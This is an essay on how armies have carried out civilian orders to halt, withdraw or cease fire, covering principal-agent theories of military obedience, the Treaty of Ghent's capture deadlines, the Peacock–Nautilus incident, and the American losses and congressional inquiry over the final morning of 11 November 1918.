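# How armed forces have carried out civilian orders to halt, withdraw or cease fire

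## What an order to stop fighting involves, and why armies usually obey

Civilian control of the military is the principle that political leaders, not officers, decide when a state uses force and when it stops. Most writing on the subject deals with coups, budgets and decisions to go to war. Orders to stop have had less attention, though they put civilian control under more strain because the troops are already in contact with an enemy, their commanders may have a plan half carried out, and the leadership usually wants a result within hours. The lag is the time between the decision to stop and the moment a given unit stops.

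The leadership that gives the order is whoever has the right to command the armed forces from outside them, elected or not: a president, a cabinet, a ruling party such as China's, or, in Japan in August 1945, the emperor acting with his government. American law draws the line quite clearly. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, writes that an act of 1958 removed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, from operational command, so that the president and the secretary of defense deal directly with the commands that fight. Elsewhere officers have had to decide for themselves which leadership had the right to command them. When the French government sought an armistice with Germany in June 1940, General Charles de Gaulle broke with it and called from London for the fight to continue. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, thinks de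 Gaulle chose rightly but set an unfortunate precedent for later relations between French soldiers and their governments.

### The kinds of order

A ceasefire is an agreed or ordered stop to shooting. It may last an afternoon, and it need not settle the conflict. An armistice, like the one of November 1918, is a formal agreement between belligerents to end active fighting before any peace treaty. A stand-down lowers a force's readiness or cancels an action it has planned. A withdrawal order requires units to leave ground they hold. It is usually the slowest to carry out because people and vehicles need roads and time. A recall brings back forces already on their way to a target or position.

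Negotiators don't keep to these distinctions. UN DPPA's *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a handbook from the United Nations department that supports peace talks, lists "stand-down", "standstill" and "normalization" among the names that parties have given to ceasefires. According to the handbook, there is no universally accepted definition of a ceasefire, so the parties decide what the word covers. In Liberia in 1993, the parties banned importing arms, altering military positions and spreading propaganda to incite hostilities. In Burundi in 2006, the definition itself ruled out torture, acts of vengeance and the recruitment of children. So a soldier can't tell from the word "ceasefire" alone whether he may dig a new trench.

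### From the decision to the last platoon

Suppose a cabinet decides at noon that its army will stop on its present line at six that evening. The ministers may agree on a halt without settling whether it covers aircraft, artillery or resupply. The general staff then turns the decision into a military order, with an hour, a time zone, a line on a map and rules on when a unit may still fire. A staff officer either settles whatever the ministers left vague or leaves it to someone lower down. UN DPPA warns that ambiguous drafting can lead to violations, which can restart a war.

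An order's effective time is the hour at which it becomes binding. PILPG's *Peace Agreement Draft Language Guide*, a collection of model clauses for negotiators, has blanks for the exact hour and date, and an optional sentence for postponing them. Some agreements leave a gap between signing and effect so that both sides can prepare, and in UN DPPA's experience the parties often underestimate how long this will take.

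The general staff sends the order to the theatre command, which passes it down through corps, divisions, brigades, battalions and companies. Each headquarters rewrites it for its own units before sending it on. A radio link may be down, or a commander may hold the order back for an hour to finish a movement, or add an explanation that changes its meaning. Eventually a lieutenant with thirty or forty soldiers hears it by radio or from a runner, and has to judge whether opposing troops who are still moving are breaking the ceasefire or haven't heard of it. Reports of compliance go back up through the same headquarters, so the leadership learns what happened largely from the people whose obedience is in question.

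Gordon Tullock, an economist who wrote about bureaucracy, estimated this kind of loss in a calculation that Wood repeats. If people at each level of a ten-level hierarchy carry out 90 per cent of their orders, the bottom level does what the top wanted only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). That figure is probably too low for a ceasefire because it doesn't allow for checking, and military staffs ask for acknowledgements and repeat important orders. If each level carried out 99 per cent of its orders, the figure would be about 90 per cent.

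But Tullock's ladder describes a single chain of command, and a front line has many units that must all stop. If a hundred platoons face the enemy and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of stopping on time, the chance that all hundred do so is only about 37 per cent. One platoon that keeps shooting can draw enemy fire along the whole line.

The results at the bottom of the chain of command fall into four broad types. In prompt execution, units stop at or near the effective time. In delay, they stop late. In reinterpretation, they follow some reading of the order while defeating its purpose, as when a brigade ordered to cease fire occupies new ground without firing a shot. In partial disregard, most of the force stops, but part of it carries on despite knowing of the order.

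These labels describe conduct without specifying motive. A halt may come late because a radio failed or because a colonel chose not to answer it, and Wood observes more generally that leaders have difficulty telling shirking from circumstances outside an officer's control. Reinterpretation is especially hard to identify when the text lacks detail. The 1997 ceasefire between India and Naga separatists had little detail. Different parts of the Indian state read it differently and each tried to shape it, and violence continued, according to research summarised by Bara, Clayton and Rustad (2021) in *Understanding Ceasefires*.

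### Why officers and soldiers obey

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist, gave what is still the dominant American account of why officers obey civilians in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He described a bargain, which he called objective control, in which civilians leave professional officers a free hand in military affairs and officers stay out of politics. The result, he wrote, is an officer corps that "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority (quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations*, 2013). On his account, a general obeys a lawful order to halt because doing so is part of being a professional officer.

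Huntington explains civilian control by military professionalism, but he defines professionalism partly as willing submission to civilians. Baker points out in *Agency Theory*, an essay on whether newer theories suit African states, that this risks being circular. He avoids the problem by treating submission as something the military gives in exchange for autonomy. An order to halt badly strains that exchange because it interferes with the conduct of operations, which civilians were supposed to leave to the military.

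Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, offered a rival account in *Armed Servants* (2003). He borrowed the economists' model of principal and agent, in which an employer (the principal) wants a job done and an employee (the agent) may want something different. Civilians choose how closely to monitor officers, who then choose to "work" or to "shirk". Working means doing what the civilians asked, in the way they specified if they specified one. Shirking in Feaver's sense can be energetic, as when a general drives his division forward all night after an order to halt. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* lists stalling and leaking to the press to undercut a policy as forms of shirking, alongside plain disobedience.

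In Feaver's model, civilians monitor officers more intrusively when monitoring is less burdensome. Officers shirk more readily when they want something very different from what the civilians want, when they expect to go undetected, and when they doubt that civilians will punish the shirking they detect. Baker notes that the doubt about punishment is Feaver's addition, since most principal-agent models take punishment for granted. The model applies only if officers see themselves as the civilians' agents and accept the civilians' right to punish them.

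Feaver worked his conditions into a formal game. A much simpler test keeps the core of it. Let G be what the officer gains by shirking, d the chance of detection, q the chance that civilians punish a breach once they have detected it, and L the size of the penalty. Shirking pays when

G > d × q × L

Monitoring a commander does little to enforce an order to halt if the government is afraid to dismiss him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a division commander is ordered to halt two kilometres short of a ridge he wants. Holding the ridge is worth 10 to him, and dismissal would be a loss of 40. He puts the chance of detection at 0.5 and the chance of dismissal if he is detected at 0.4. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so he keeps going. If the government sends a liaison officer with a radio to his headquarters, the chance of detection rises to 0.9, the expected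 penalty rises to 14.4, and he stops. But if taking the ridge would make him a national hero and the chance of dismissal drops to 0.2, the expected penalty falls to 7.2 and he keeps going even with the liaison officer there.

The same calculation can include honour, because Feaver treats the officer's ethic of obedience as one preference among several. If this commander would lose 3 in self-respect by disobeying, his net gain is 7 and he halts even at the original odds. The two theories are therefore less opposed than they look, and differ mainly over how much self-respect contributes to obedience. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, observe that generals and admirals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works, which sounds more like habit than calculation.

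Few of the controls that Feaver lists work fast enough for a ceasefire. Audits, hearings and budget cuts take months. A government with six hours can use rules of engagement (standing instructions on when a unit may use force), direct reporting, the threat of dismissal, and third parties such as the press or a rival service, which Feaver calls "fire alarms". Outside monitors can also serve as fire alarms. But Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as commanders see better technology taking away their autonomy, they bargain tacitly with the president over how much he will commit to a crisis.

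Critics have objected to this picture of officers. Desch, writing about earlier work of the same kind, called the principal-agent approach more a framework than a theory. He thought that it should predict constant tension, when tension in fact varies, and he doubted that it would apply well outside the United States. Variation is less of a problem for Feaver's theory, because its conditions can change from one decade to the next. The doubt about other countries is a stronger objection, since Feaver himself limits the theory to countries where soldiers accept civilian punishment. Baker thinks that limit is too strict and argues that regional bodies such as the African Union can provide some of the monitoring and punishment that a weak government can't.

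Another objection is that the model treats all officers alike. *Principled Agents* (2017) keeps Feaver's framework but adds the culture of each service, so that a marine and an airman may respond differently to the same order. Wood points out that, unlike in the simple model, American chiefs serve Congress as well as the president, and one may reward what the other would punish.

Punishment is erratic too. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two American cases in which they see little doubt of insubordination. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, who had defied him during the Korean War, but Colin Powell finished his term after blocking President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. The two cases would give very different estimates of q.

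There is also a moral objection to the word "shirking". Some people defend military resistance as experts stopping civilians from making serious mistakes. *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (Sulmasy and Yoo, 2007) reports both this view and the opposite one. Feaver replies that in a democracy civilians "have the right to be wrong". That seems the better starting point for an order to stop, because the leadership may have reasons, such as a secret negotiation, that a divisional commander can't know about.

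None of this explains much about the platoon. A private soldier is subject to military law, the habits of training and the opinion of the people beside him. He rarely gains personally from taking more ground, and he wants to live. Baker writes that, in Feaver's account, the military prefers honour, autonomy, and policies that offer overwhelming superiority without needless risk to life. The wish to avoid needless risk usually favours stopping, which is probably a large part of why most orders to stop succeed. The wish for superiority can favour fighting on, above all for a commander who thinks a halt will leave his troops exposed or give the enemy time to recover.

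### Famous failures and the wider record

Historians write mostly about the cases that went wrong, because a battalion that stops when ordered gets a line in a war diary, while one that fights on leads to an inquiry and several memoirs. Desch judges civilian control by who prevails when civilian and military preferences diverge. He concedes that looking only at disputes may overstate how much conflict there is, but argues that it can still show what makes conflict rise and fall. Similarly, well-documented failures show how an order to stop can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

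*Ceasefires in Civil Conflict* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) says that, until recently, research on ceasefires in civil wars consisted largely of case studies and guidance notes for practitioners. The main attempt to improve on this is the ETH/PRIO dataset, named after research institutes in Zurich and Oslo. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) counts 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts across 66 countries between 1989 and 2020, ranging from one-sided verbal declarations to detailed written agreements. Bara, Clayton and Rustad report that about a third of ongoing civil conflicts have at least one ceasefire in any given year, and that violence rarely stops when the parties declare a ceasefire.

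That last finding does not show mass disobedience. A ceasefire can break down without any soldier ignoring an order to stop, because a government orders its troops back into action or because a splinter group never accepted it. Continued shooting does not always mean failure, either. Parties may want a ceasefire to build trust or let aid through, and it can do either while some violence goes on. A single success rate for all 2,202 ceasefires would mix two-day humanitarian pauses with permanent settlements. Some patterns do appear in narrower groups. Long-term truces, in which the sides cooperate without settling their dispute, have occurred in more than a third of separatist conflicts since 1989 but are rare where rebels want to take over the central government.

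How long ceasefires last, and why, is less settled. Braithwaite and Butcher (2023), in *Muddying the Waters*, found little systematic work on the question for civil wars. For wars between states, the standard study is Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004), which examined ceasefires from 1946 to 1998 and concluded that strong agreements markedly lower the risk of another war. Helpful provisions can include demilitarised zones, commissions to resolve disputes, peacekeepers and outside guarantees. Fortna also tested whether states write strong agreements only where peace was coming anyway, and found that they usually put more effort into the hardest cases. A simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would therefore, if anything, understate the benefit.

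Monitored ceasefires tend to last longer, both between states and within them, but Bara, Clayton and Rustad report that about 70 per cent of those in the civil-war data have no provision for monitoring or verification. Monitoring doesn't make up for a lack of commitment by the parties. A UN mission largely failed to stop the violence in the Yemeni port of Hodeidah after the 2018 agreement there, partly because the agreement was poor. But monitors can pass credible information between the sides after an alleged breach. This matters because each side has trouble telling an enemy unit that hasn't heard about the ceasefire from one that has decided to break it. Mistaken or disproportionate retaliation can then restart the fighting, as Claudia Wiehler showed with two ceasefires in the southern Philippines.

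## Getting the order to distant units

A unit may keep fighting after a ceasefire because the order to stop has not reached it, or because its commander thinks the order is a trick. Before the electric telegraph, delivering the order could take months, so governments wrote treaties on the assumption that some of their own forces would keep fighting without knowing about the peace.

### The calendar in the Treaty of Ghent

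British and American negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, on 24 December 1814. Article I ended hostilities as soon as both governments had ratified the treaty, and Article II required them to immediately send out orders to stop fighting. Article II also covered ships captured before those orders arrived. The full text, in the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, sets six time limits, depending on where the capture took place.

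| Waters | Days after ratification | Limit ran out |
|---|---|---|
| Coast of North America from 23° to 50° north, and the Atlantic as far east as 36° west | 12 | 1 March 1815 |
| Rest of the Atlantic north of the equator, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| North Seas, Baltic and Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| Atlantic from the equator south to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
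| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| All other parts of the world | 120 | 17 June |

The dates in the last column count from 17 February 1815, the ratification date given in the margin of the *Treaty of Peace and Amity* in the official collection of American statutes.

The time limit for each area of sea decided only whether a captured ship had to be returned. A side had to give back any ship its captains took after the limit, even if they had not heard about the peace, but could keep ships taken earlier. The limits did not permit fighting for another 120 days, because Article I ended the war everywhere at ratification.

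Several captures followed ratification. On 20 February, three days after it, the American frigate *Constitution* took two British warships, *Cyane* and *Levant*, near Madeira. Theodore Roosevelt counts 19 British dead in Chapter IX of *The Naval War of 1812* (1882). A British squadron recaptured *Levant* in the Cape Verde Islands on 11 March. Both actions fell within the 30-day limit, so the treaty let the Americans keep *Cyane* and the British keep *Levant*.

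An American privateer, a private ship licensed to attack enemy trade, captured the British merchant ship *Hercules* east of Barbados on 24 February, well within the time limit. The Royal Navy recaptured her off the Bahamas on 9 March, eight days after the 12-day limit had run out there, so the British had to return her to the Americans.

A privateer captured another British merchant ship, the *Anne*, off the Spanish part of St Domingo on 13 March, with six days of the West Indian limit left. Her owner sued to get her back. In *The Anne* (1818), Justice Joseph Story of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ship and cargo had been lawfully captured, but his reasoning concerned neutral waters and he did not discuss the treaty's time limits. According to Schindel (2013), in *The Anne, 16 U.S. 435 (1818)*, many vessels were likewise captured after ratification.

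The scheme worked even if no one reached the captain. He could fight in good faith off Brazil, and a court could later decide who owned any captured property from the place and date of capture. But that only helped with property that still existed. On 23 March the American sloop *Hornet* fought the British brig *Penguin* off Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic. By Roosevelt's account, 14 of *Penguin*'s men died, and the Americans destroyed her afterwards because she was too badly damaged to keep.

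### New Orleans

The war was not yet over when the armies fought at New Orleans on 8 January 1815, although the battle is the best-known example of fighting that went on because news of peace came late. Article XI of the Treaty of Ghent, as transcribed by the National Archives, made the treaty binding only once both sides had ratified it and exchanged the ratifications, which they had not yet done. The National Archives' own introduction to the treaty repeats the common account and places the battle after the official peace.

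Ratification took until the middle of February. Britain ratified within days of the signing, according to Christopher Klein, a writer for History.com, but the treaty did not reach Washington until 14 February, and the Senate approved it on the 16th. Glenn Williams, a historian at the US Army's Center of Military History, makes the same correction in the Army News Service's *Battle of New Orleans* (2015), though he dates ratification by both sides and the proclamation of peace to 18 February. There was no order to stop on 8 January, so neither the American commander, Andrew Jackson, nor the British commander, Sir Edward Pakenham, could have disobeyed one.

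Pakenham may have had orders not to halt. Military Times (2015) reports that the historian Ronald Drez found secret instructions from October 1814 that directed Pakenham to fight on regardless of any peace deal and capture New Orleans. These instructions may reflect uncertainty about ratification rather than bad faith. The signing bound neither government, and London could not be sure that the Americans would ratify, so a general who halted on news of it might have stopped for a peace that never took effect. The negotiators evidently expected more fighting too, because Article I covers the return of territory "which may be taken after the signing of this Treaty".

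Slow communication across the Atlantic probably did cause the battle. The treaty spent most of the 52 days between its signing and its arrival in Washington at sea, and the Senate then took two days to approve it. If the negotiators had been able to telegraph the text, both governments might well have ratified it before 8 January. A fast courier to Jackson's camp would have made no difference, because there was nothing yet for him to carry.

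### Peacock and Nautilus

A better example of an army or navy fighting on after the peace occurred in the Sunda Strait, off Java, on 30 June 1815. This was 133 days after ratification, beyond the longest time limit in the treaty. The American sloop *Peacock*, under Master Commandant Lewis Warrington, had left New York in January, before the treaty reached America. She was flying British colours as a disguise when she met *Nautilus*, a much smaller East India Company brig.

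*Nautilus*'s captain, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, had just received official confirmation of the peace. According to the USS Constitution Museum (2015), he mistook Warrington's ship for a British one and sent a boat across with the news, and Warrington's crew seized the men in it. Bartlett, the brig's purser, swore that he had mentioned the peace before the Americans sent him below, but Warrington denied it.

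Boyce then hailed *Peacock* to ask whether she knew about the peace. Warrington acknowledged the question in his own letter, but wrote that he had thought it a ruse to let the brig reach the protection of a nearby fort. He ordered Boyce to haul down his flag, Boyce refused, and *Peacock* opened fire. The fire killed or wounded fifteen people, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War) i*. Boyce survived but lost a leg. Warrington satisfied himself that the peace was real and returned the brig the next day. A court of inquiry in Boston later cleared him of all blame.

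Warrington had some reason to be suspicious. The news came from an enemy who stood to gain if he believed it, and he was himself flying a British flag as a deception. But Roosevelt, who generally admires American captains, thinks it impossible that Bartlett kept quiet about the peace. He also points out that Warrington had more than twice the brig's strength and could have kept her within half a pistol shot while he looked into the report. This criticism seems right, because the prisoners said there was proof of the peace in President Madison's own proclamation. Checking would have meant a short delay and perhaps the loss of a small prize if they were lying, while firing meant killing people in peacetime if they were telling the truth.

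The museum takes a harsher view, that Warrington was determined to have "a little brush" with the British and tried to provoke one. If so, the message got through and he chose to ignore it. The court's verdict doesn't settle the matter, because a captain might have fired out of honest doubt or a wish to fight, and in either case he would probably tell the court that he had been in doubt.

A similar incident took place that March on the coast of Georgia, but doubt about the peace can't explain it. Captain Bartholomew of HMS *Erebus* received official word of the peace on 25 February. About three weeks later he met an American gunboat carrying dispatches to his own admiral, ordered her to stop, and fired on her when her commander refused to surrender. Nobody aboard was hurt, and Bartholomew apologised and let her go. Roosevelt calls the attack quite as wanton as Warrington's, though he could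 have judged it more harshly, since Bartholomew had known about the peace for weeks.

### A scattered force in East Africa

By 1918 the telegraph had removed most of the delay in sending messages overseas. On 11 November, news of the armistice with Germany spread around Europe within the hour, although troops on the Western Front kept fighting until it took effect at 11am. A telegram from Europe to East Africa took between a couple of hours and a day, according to *The war that did not end at 11am on 11 November* (2018), an article on the British government's history blog.

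The British General Staff could telegraph its headquarters in East Africa from London, but getting a message from there to the German forces was difficult. Their commander, Major General Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, had kept his scattered force out of Allied hands for four years. On 10 November 1918, the day before the armistice, the General Staff telegraphed the headquarters to ask "what would be the quickest way of sending a message to von Lettow?" It wondered whether a despatch rider could get from Langenburg to Kasama.

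The two sides fought again on 12 November, and Lettow-Vorbeck learned only later that the war had ended. A truce followed, and he formally surrendered at Abercorn, in what is now Zambia, on 25 November. The fighting on the 12th shows that the shooting took at least a day to stop after the armistice. The full two weeks should not be counted as delay, because the surrender was a separate step that he carried out under agreed instructions.

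The telegram of 10 November also shows that the British staff started looking for a way to reach Lettow-Vorbeck, an enemy commander, before there was anything to send. If they had waited for the armistice to be signed, they would have lost another day or more. He was hard to reach because his force had survived by dispersing and staying hard to find.

### Why a true order can look like a forgery

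Warrington's excuse points to a problem that better roads and cables don't solve. The enemy can forge an order to stop with only a sheet of paper or a shouted sentence, and if the trick works, they get away or gain time to prepare an attack. Officers therefore have good reason to distrust any such message that reaches them through the enemy, which is often the only way it can reach a cut-off unit.

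An army or warship in the middle of a campaign normally carries on when it hears nothing from higher command. A commander who rejects a doubtful order to stop is therefore following the last order he was sure of, and he may feel that he has made no decision at all. To convince him, the sender has to supply evidence that the enemy could not have faked.

The extreme case is Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army officer who stayed in the jungle of the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, nearly 29 years after Japan surrendered. He received early and repeated news that the war had ended, including leaflets that he dismissed as enemy tricks, but he came out only when his former commander travelled to the island and gave him the order in person.

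Anyone with a printing press could have produced the leaflets, so more of them were no more convincing to Onoda. He could recognise his old commander, who also had the standing to cancel his orders because he belonged to the chain of command that had issued them. Either of these alone might not have been enough. A relative is easy to recognise but can't relieve an officer of his duty, and a signed order from a general Onoda had never met could be forged.

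An order can be carried by someone the recipient knows, but this is slow and depends on that person being alive and willing to go. Japan's emperor did something similar in August 1945, when he sent envoys to his commands overseas. When there is no time for travel, the sender and recipient can use a secret they agreed on beforehand and the enemy doesn't have, as nuclear forces do with coded orders. A written proclamation falls between these two methods. Madison's proclamation was good evidence of peace, but only if a captain was willing to read it before firing.

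### What faster communication changed

The Ghent calendar allowed up to 120 days for news of the peace to reach ships. With radio and satellite links, a headquarters can now reach most of its units in minutes.

Radio's more important advantage, at least in getting an order believed, may be that the recipient can check it. Warrington had no way to check the news with his own government. *Peacock* needed about four months to get home from Java, so an answer from Washington would have taken about eight. An officer with a working radio who suspects a trick has much less excuse for guessing, because he can call his own headquarters and have the order repeated with the proper code.

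An order sent by radio may not reach a patrol that is keeping radio silence to stay hidden, a unit whose radio has failed, or one whose signals the enemy is jamming. Somebody may still have to go and find the unit. An enemy who has captured the codes can also send a forged halt to a whole army as quickly as its own commanders can send a real one, so officers still need a way to check the order without using the same radio.

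## The hours between signing and the ceasefire

By November 1918 a headquarters on the Western Front could reach its corps and divisions by telephone within minutes, but a runner often had to carry the message the last few kilometres to the forward companies. If the ceasefire had taken effect at signing, thousands of soldiers would have been in breach of it before they heard about it. Under the terms in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Conditions of the Armistice Concluded With Germany*, hostilities on land and in the air were to end six hours after signing. According to the U.S. Army's *Armistice left some New York Guard Soldiers with mixed feelings*, Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander-in-chief, wanted the six hours so that his generals could get the word out.

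A delay before a ceasefire gives troops reasons to keep fighting until it takes effect. In his ceasefire telegram, reproduced in the extract from his memoirs titled *11 November as narrated by Marshal Foch*, Foch told Allied troops not to go beyond the line they had reached at 11:00 and to record that line precisely. A division would therefore keep whatever ground it held at that hour. Gunners also had a reason to keep firing, since they would have to load up any shells they had left. Ricker (2018), in *Massachusetts Great War Killed In Action on 11-11*, writes that artillery fire sped up as the hour approached, though some crews supposedly aimed where they thought nobody was. The delay also offered a last chance at distinction. A US Navy railway gun fired its final shot at 10:57:30, timed to land just before the ceasefire, according to a 2017 First Army newsletter on DVIDS, the US military's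 media service.

The ground was worth very little, because the armistice obliged Germany to leave France, Belgium and Luxembourg within fourteen days and let the Allies occupy Germany west of the Rhine. A village taken at 10:30 would matter only if the armistice broke down, which was possible because its first term ran for just 36 days.

### The morning of 11 November

Foch met the German delegation on 8 November and gave it 72 hours to accept his terms. The chief delegate, Matthias Erzberger, begged him to stop the fighting at once, according to Joseph Persico's 2005 article on the last day of the war (HistoryNet). Foch refused. The next day he telegraphed the Allied commanders that the enemy was retreating along the whole front, and appealed to their energy and initiative "to make decisive the results obtained" (*Ferdinand Foch's Telegram to Allied Commanders-in-Chief, 9 November 1918*).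 General John Pershing, commander of the American Expeditionary Forces, sent matching orders to his two armies at 9 that evening, according to his official report (USGenNet).

At about 4 a.m. on the 11th, US Marines reached a pontoon bridge thirty inches wide over the Meuse and began to cross under machine-gun fire. By 4:30 they and the infantry of the 89th Division had taken Pouilly on the far bank. The delegates were still talking. They agreed the final text at 5:05 and signed at 5:10, but made 5:00 the official time of signing, which put the ceasefire at 11:00.

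The Eiffel Tower radio station broadcast the news uncoded, in French shortly afterwards and in English at 6:14. Ricker points out that radio operators had good reason to believe it, because they all knew the sound of the region's biggest station and nobody could jam it. Foch's headquarters notified Pershing at 6:00. The State Department announced the signing in Washington at 2:45 a.m., or 7:45 in Paris, according to the newspaper writer Elmo Scott Watson, so people there could have known more than three hours before the ceasefire. The front-line soldiers of the American 81st Division heard at 11:00, according to the U.S. Army's *War ends 99 years ago; sets stage for World War II*.

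Pershing notified his commanders that the armistice had been signed and that hostilities would cease at 11:00, but he did not say what they should do until then. Foch's telegram had the same gap, as did the message that a motorcycle rider brought to a British battery in Belgium (Hastings, 2018, *No firing will take place after this hour*). Pershing therefore passed on an omission that began above him, though he could have corrected it for his own army with one sentence.

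### Commanders under the same notice

Persico sorts the American generals roughly into careerists who saw a last chance for glory and officers who thought it mad to sacrifice lives for ground they could soon walk into. His example of restraint is Major General William Haan of the 32nd Division. A brigade commander telephoned to ask if he could attack to straighten a dent in his line, and Haan replied that he would not throw away lives to tidy up a map. In Persico's account, the division started no attacks that morning.

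Haan's letter to his wife, written that evening, gives a different account. The 32nd Division's *Meuse – Argonne Campaign*, an online unit history, quotes him as saying that the division resumed its attack at 6:30, received orders at 7:00 to stop the battle, and got it "stopped entirely at 10:45". Some of the infantry had already gone over the top, and runners had to chase them. One of his chaplains died at 10:40. So Haan did refuse one attack, but he was also stopping another, because he believed he had been ordered to. Either someone above him had added an instruction that other divisions didn't get, or he read the bare notice as an order. His letter is also the best evidence that the six hours had a purpose, because Haan needed nearly four of them to stop a single division.

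Persico presents Major General William Wright of the 89th Division as the opposite case. Wright wanted to take the town of Stenay partly because his men had gone a long time without proper baths and he expected to find baths there. Persico describes Stenay as "paid for in blood" and puts the division's losses in the final hours at 365, including 61 dead.

The men who took Stenay had no casualties. The regimental history quoted in Roads to the Great War's *AEF's 353rd Infantry in Stenay, France, on Armistice Day 1918* (2021) says Company A crossed the flooded Meuse in fog, over wrecked lock gates and a makeshift timber footbridge, and reported at 10:00 that it held the town. The 365 casualties must have come from elsewhere on the division's front, in particular the crossings near Pouilly, where one howitzer shell killed twenty men. Some of these losses probably came before the signing. Wright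 also made his decision before the signing, since the battalion received its order to take Stenay the previous evening. But he can be blamed for letting the attack go ahead after the news arrived, when his men faced a river crossing that they expected to be deadly. They could not bathe in Stenay straight away, because its water system was completely out of action, according to a later chapter of the same history in the Kansas Collection's *Stenay*, which dates the German evacuation of the town to 9 November.

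Elsewhere, orders changed several times in a morning. The 91st Division, in Belgium, was due to attack across the Scheldt when its headquarters learned at 8:00 that Germany had signed and that it should stand down, according to Football Archaeology's *Preparing for Battle November 10 1918*. The staff of the 26th Division thought their infantry had been spared too, but an hour later new orders sent it forward at 9:30, according to *The Veteran Transformation of November 11, 1918* by the military blogger Angry Staff Officer (2015). One of its regiments, the 104th Infantry, was ordered to hold fifteen minutes before it was due to attack. Shortly before 11:00 it was ordered forward again, and it advanced two or three hundred yards, which straightened the line.

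In the 81st Division a regimental commander told his men to take cover for the last hours. A superior overruled him, and with forty minutes left the troops received the order to "Advance at once". Persico gives the division's losses that morning as 461, including 66 killed. One regiment, the 321st Infantry, lost 231 of these men between 6:00 and 11:00. Some of the division's officers had known that an armistice might be coming. NCpedia's *WWI* describes a captain in an ambulance company who told his men on the night of the 10th that there could be an armistice at 11:00, asked them to tell nobody, and had them prepare for casualties from the morning's attack.

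The notice reached a brigade of the 79th Division at 10:44. Its commander, Brigadier General William Nicholson, ordered "absolutely no let-up until 11:00 a.m." At 10:59, Private Henry Gunther charged a German machine-gun post. The crew tried to wave him back, then shot him dead. The army had reduced Gunther from sergeant to private that year for a letter complaining about conditions, and his comrades told a *Baltimore Sun* reporter that he had become obsessed with redeeming himself. After his death the army restored his rank and awarded him the Distinguished Service Cross.

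### How many casualties the delay caused

The US Army's adjutant general counted 268 Americans killed in action and 2,769 seriously wounded between midnight and 11:00. Persico thinks this is too low because it left out the divisions fighting alongside the British and French, and because some units had reported more losses than the official tally showed. He estimates that at least 320 Americans were killed and more than 3,240 seriously wounded. For all armies, he puts the dead, wounded and missing at close to 11,000, including about 4,120 Germans, 2,400 from the British Empire and 1,170 French, though his figures add up to about 11,250 with the Americans. The First Army newsletter gives a total of 10,944 casualties, of whom 2,738 were killed.

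None of these figures measures the losses the delay caused. The American count starts at midnight, five hours before the signing, so it includes much of the fighting on the Meuse, where Persico puts the losses at more than 1,100. A better-worded ceasefire notice could not have prevented those losses. The figure for the 321st Infantry is more useful because it covers almost exactly the hours after Pershing learned of the armistice.

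It is also doubtful that fighting surged on the last day. By Persico's figures, an average of 2,250 soldiers died on the Western Front each day, not far below the 2,738 who died on the last day. The average is a rough guide because it combines quiet periods with great battles, but it suggests that most of the front carried on much as usual until 11:00, while a few commanders made a special effort.

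### Pershing's defence and the inquiry

Families wrote to Congress to ask why men had died that morning, and Representative Alvan Fuller asked Pershing at a hearing in November 1919. Pershing answered that nobody had known whether the Germans sincerely wanted an armistice or were trying to gain time, and that talk of one gave a judicious commander no grounds to relax. He said nobody could have known when the delegates would sign or what hour they would fix. When Fuller pressed him in writing, he added that he had been obeying Foch's order of 9 November to keep up the pressure until the ceasefire took effect, and that he had not known of the signing before 6:00 on the 11th. In his official report he wrote that he had arranged in advance for the news to reach the troops promptly. He wrote that some fighting continued past 11:00 east of the Meuse because the advance there had been fast and communication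 across the river was difficult.

Persico calls the claim of ignorance disingenuous because Pershing had known Foch's deadline for days, but that seems too harsh. The deadline, 11:00 on the 11th, was for the German reply, and if the delegates had signed at ten that morning, the fighting would have continued until four in the afternoon. Overnight radio traffic made a signing look likely, but a commander can reasonably keep fighting until the enemy has signed. The fighting also had a bargaining purpose. Brigadier General Fox Conner, Pershing's chief of operations, testified that one American army had brought an attack forward to the 10th partly to influence the German delegates.

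The defence is much weaker for the five hours after 6:00. By then the Germans had signed, and Pershing knew when the ceasefire would begin. His point about the Meuse counts against him here, because troops who cross a river in the last hours are harder to reach with the order to stop.

A House subcommittee took this up under Royal Johnson, a Republican who had served in Gunther's regiment. Oscar Bland, another Republican, asked Conner why the notice had not told commanders to stop as soon as possible to save lives. Conner conceded that such an order would not have endangered American forces, but denied that it would have been better. Lieutenant General Hunter Liggett, who had commanded the First Army, thought the man on the spot had to judge, but added that as a division commander he would not have stopped early himself. The subcommittee's counsel, Samuel Ansell, had difficulty finding any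 authority for a division commander to stop early, given Foch's order and Pershing's notice.

John Sherburne, a former artillery commander in the 92nd Division, a Black division with many white officers, said that he and his operations officer had telephoned division, corps and army headquarters to ask whether they could call off that morning's attack. Each headquarters told them that the order stood. Sherburne did not believe that Pershing had personally ordered the attack, and blamed him at most for not stopping what others had planned. He thought that the General Staff judged divisions by the ground they gained, and that division commanders were terrified of the Staff. He admitted that he would have given way to that pressure too, and would "far rather have been killed" than demoted.

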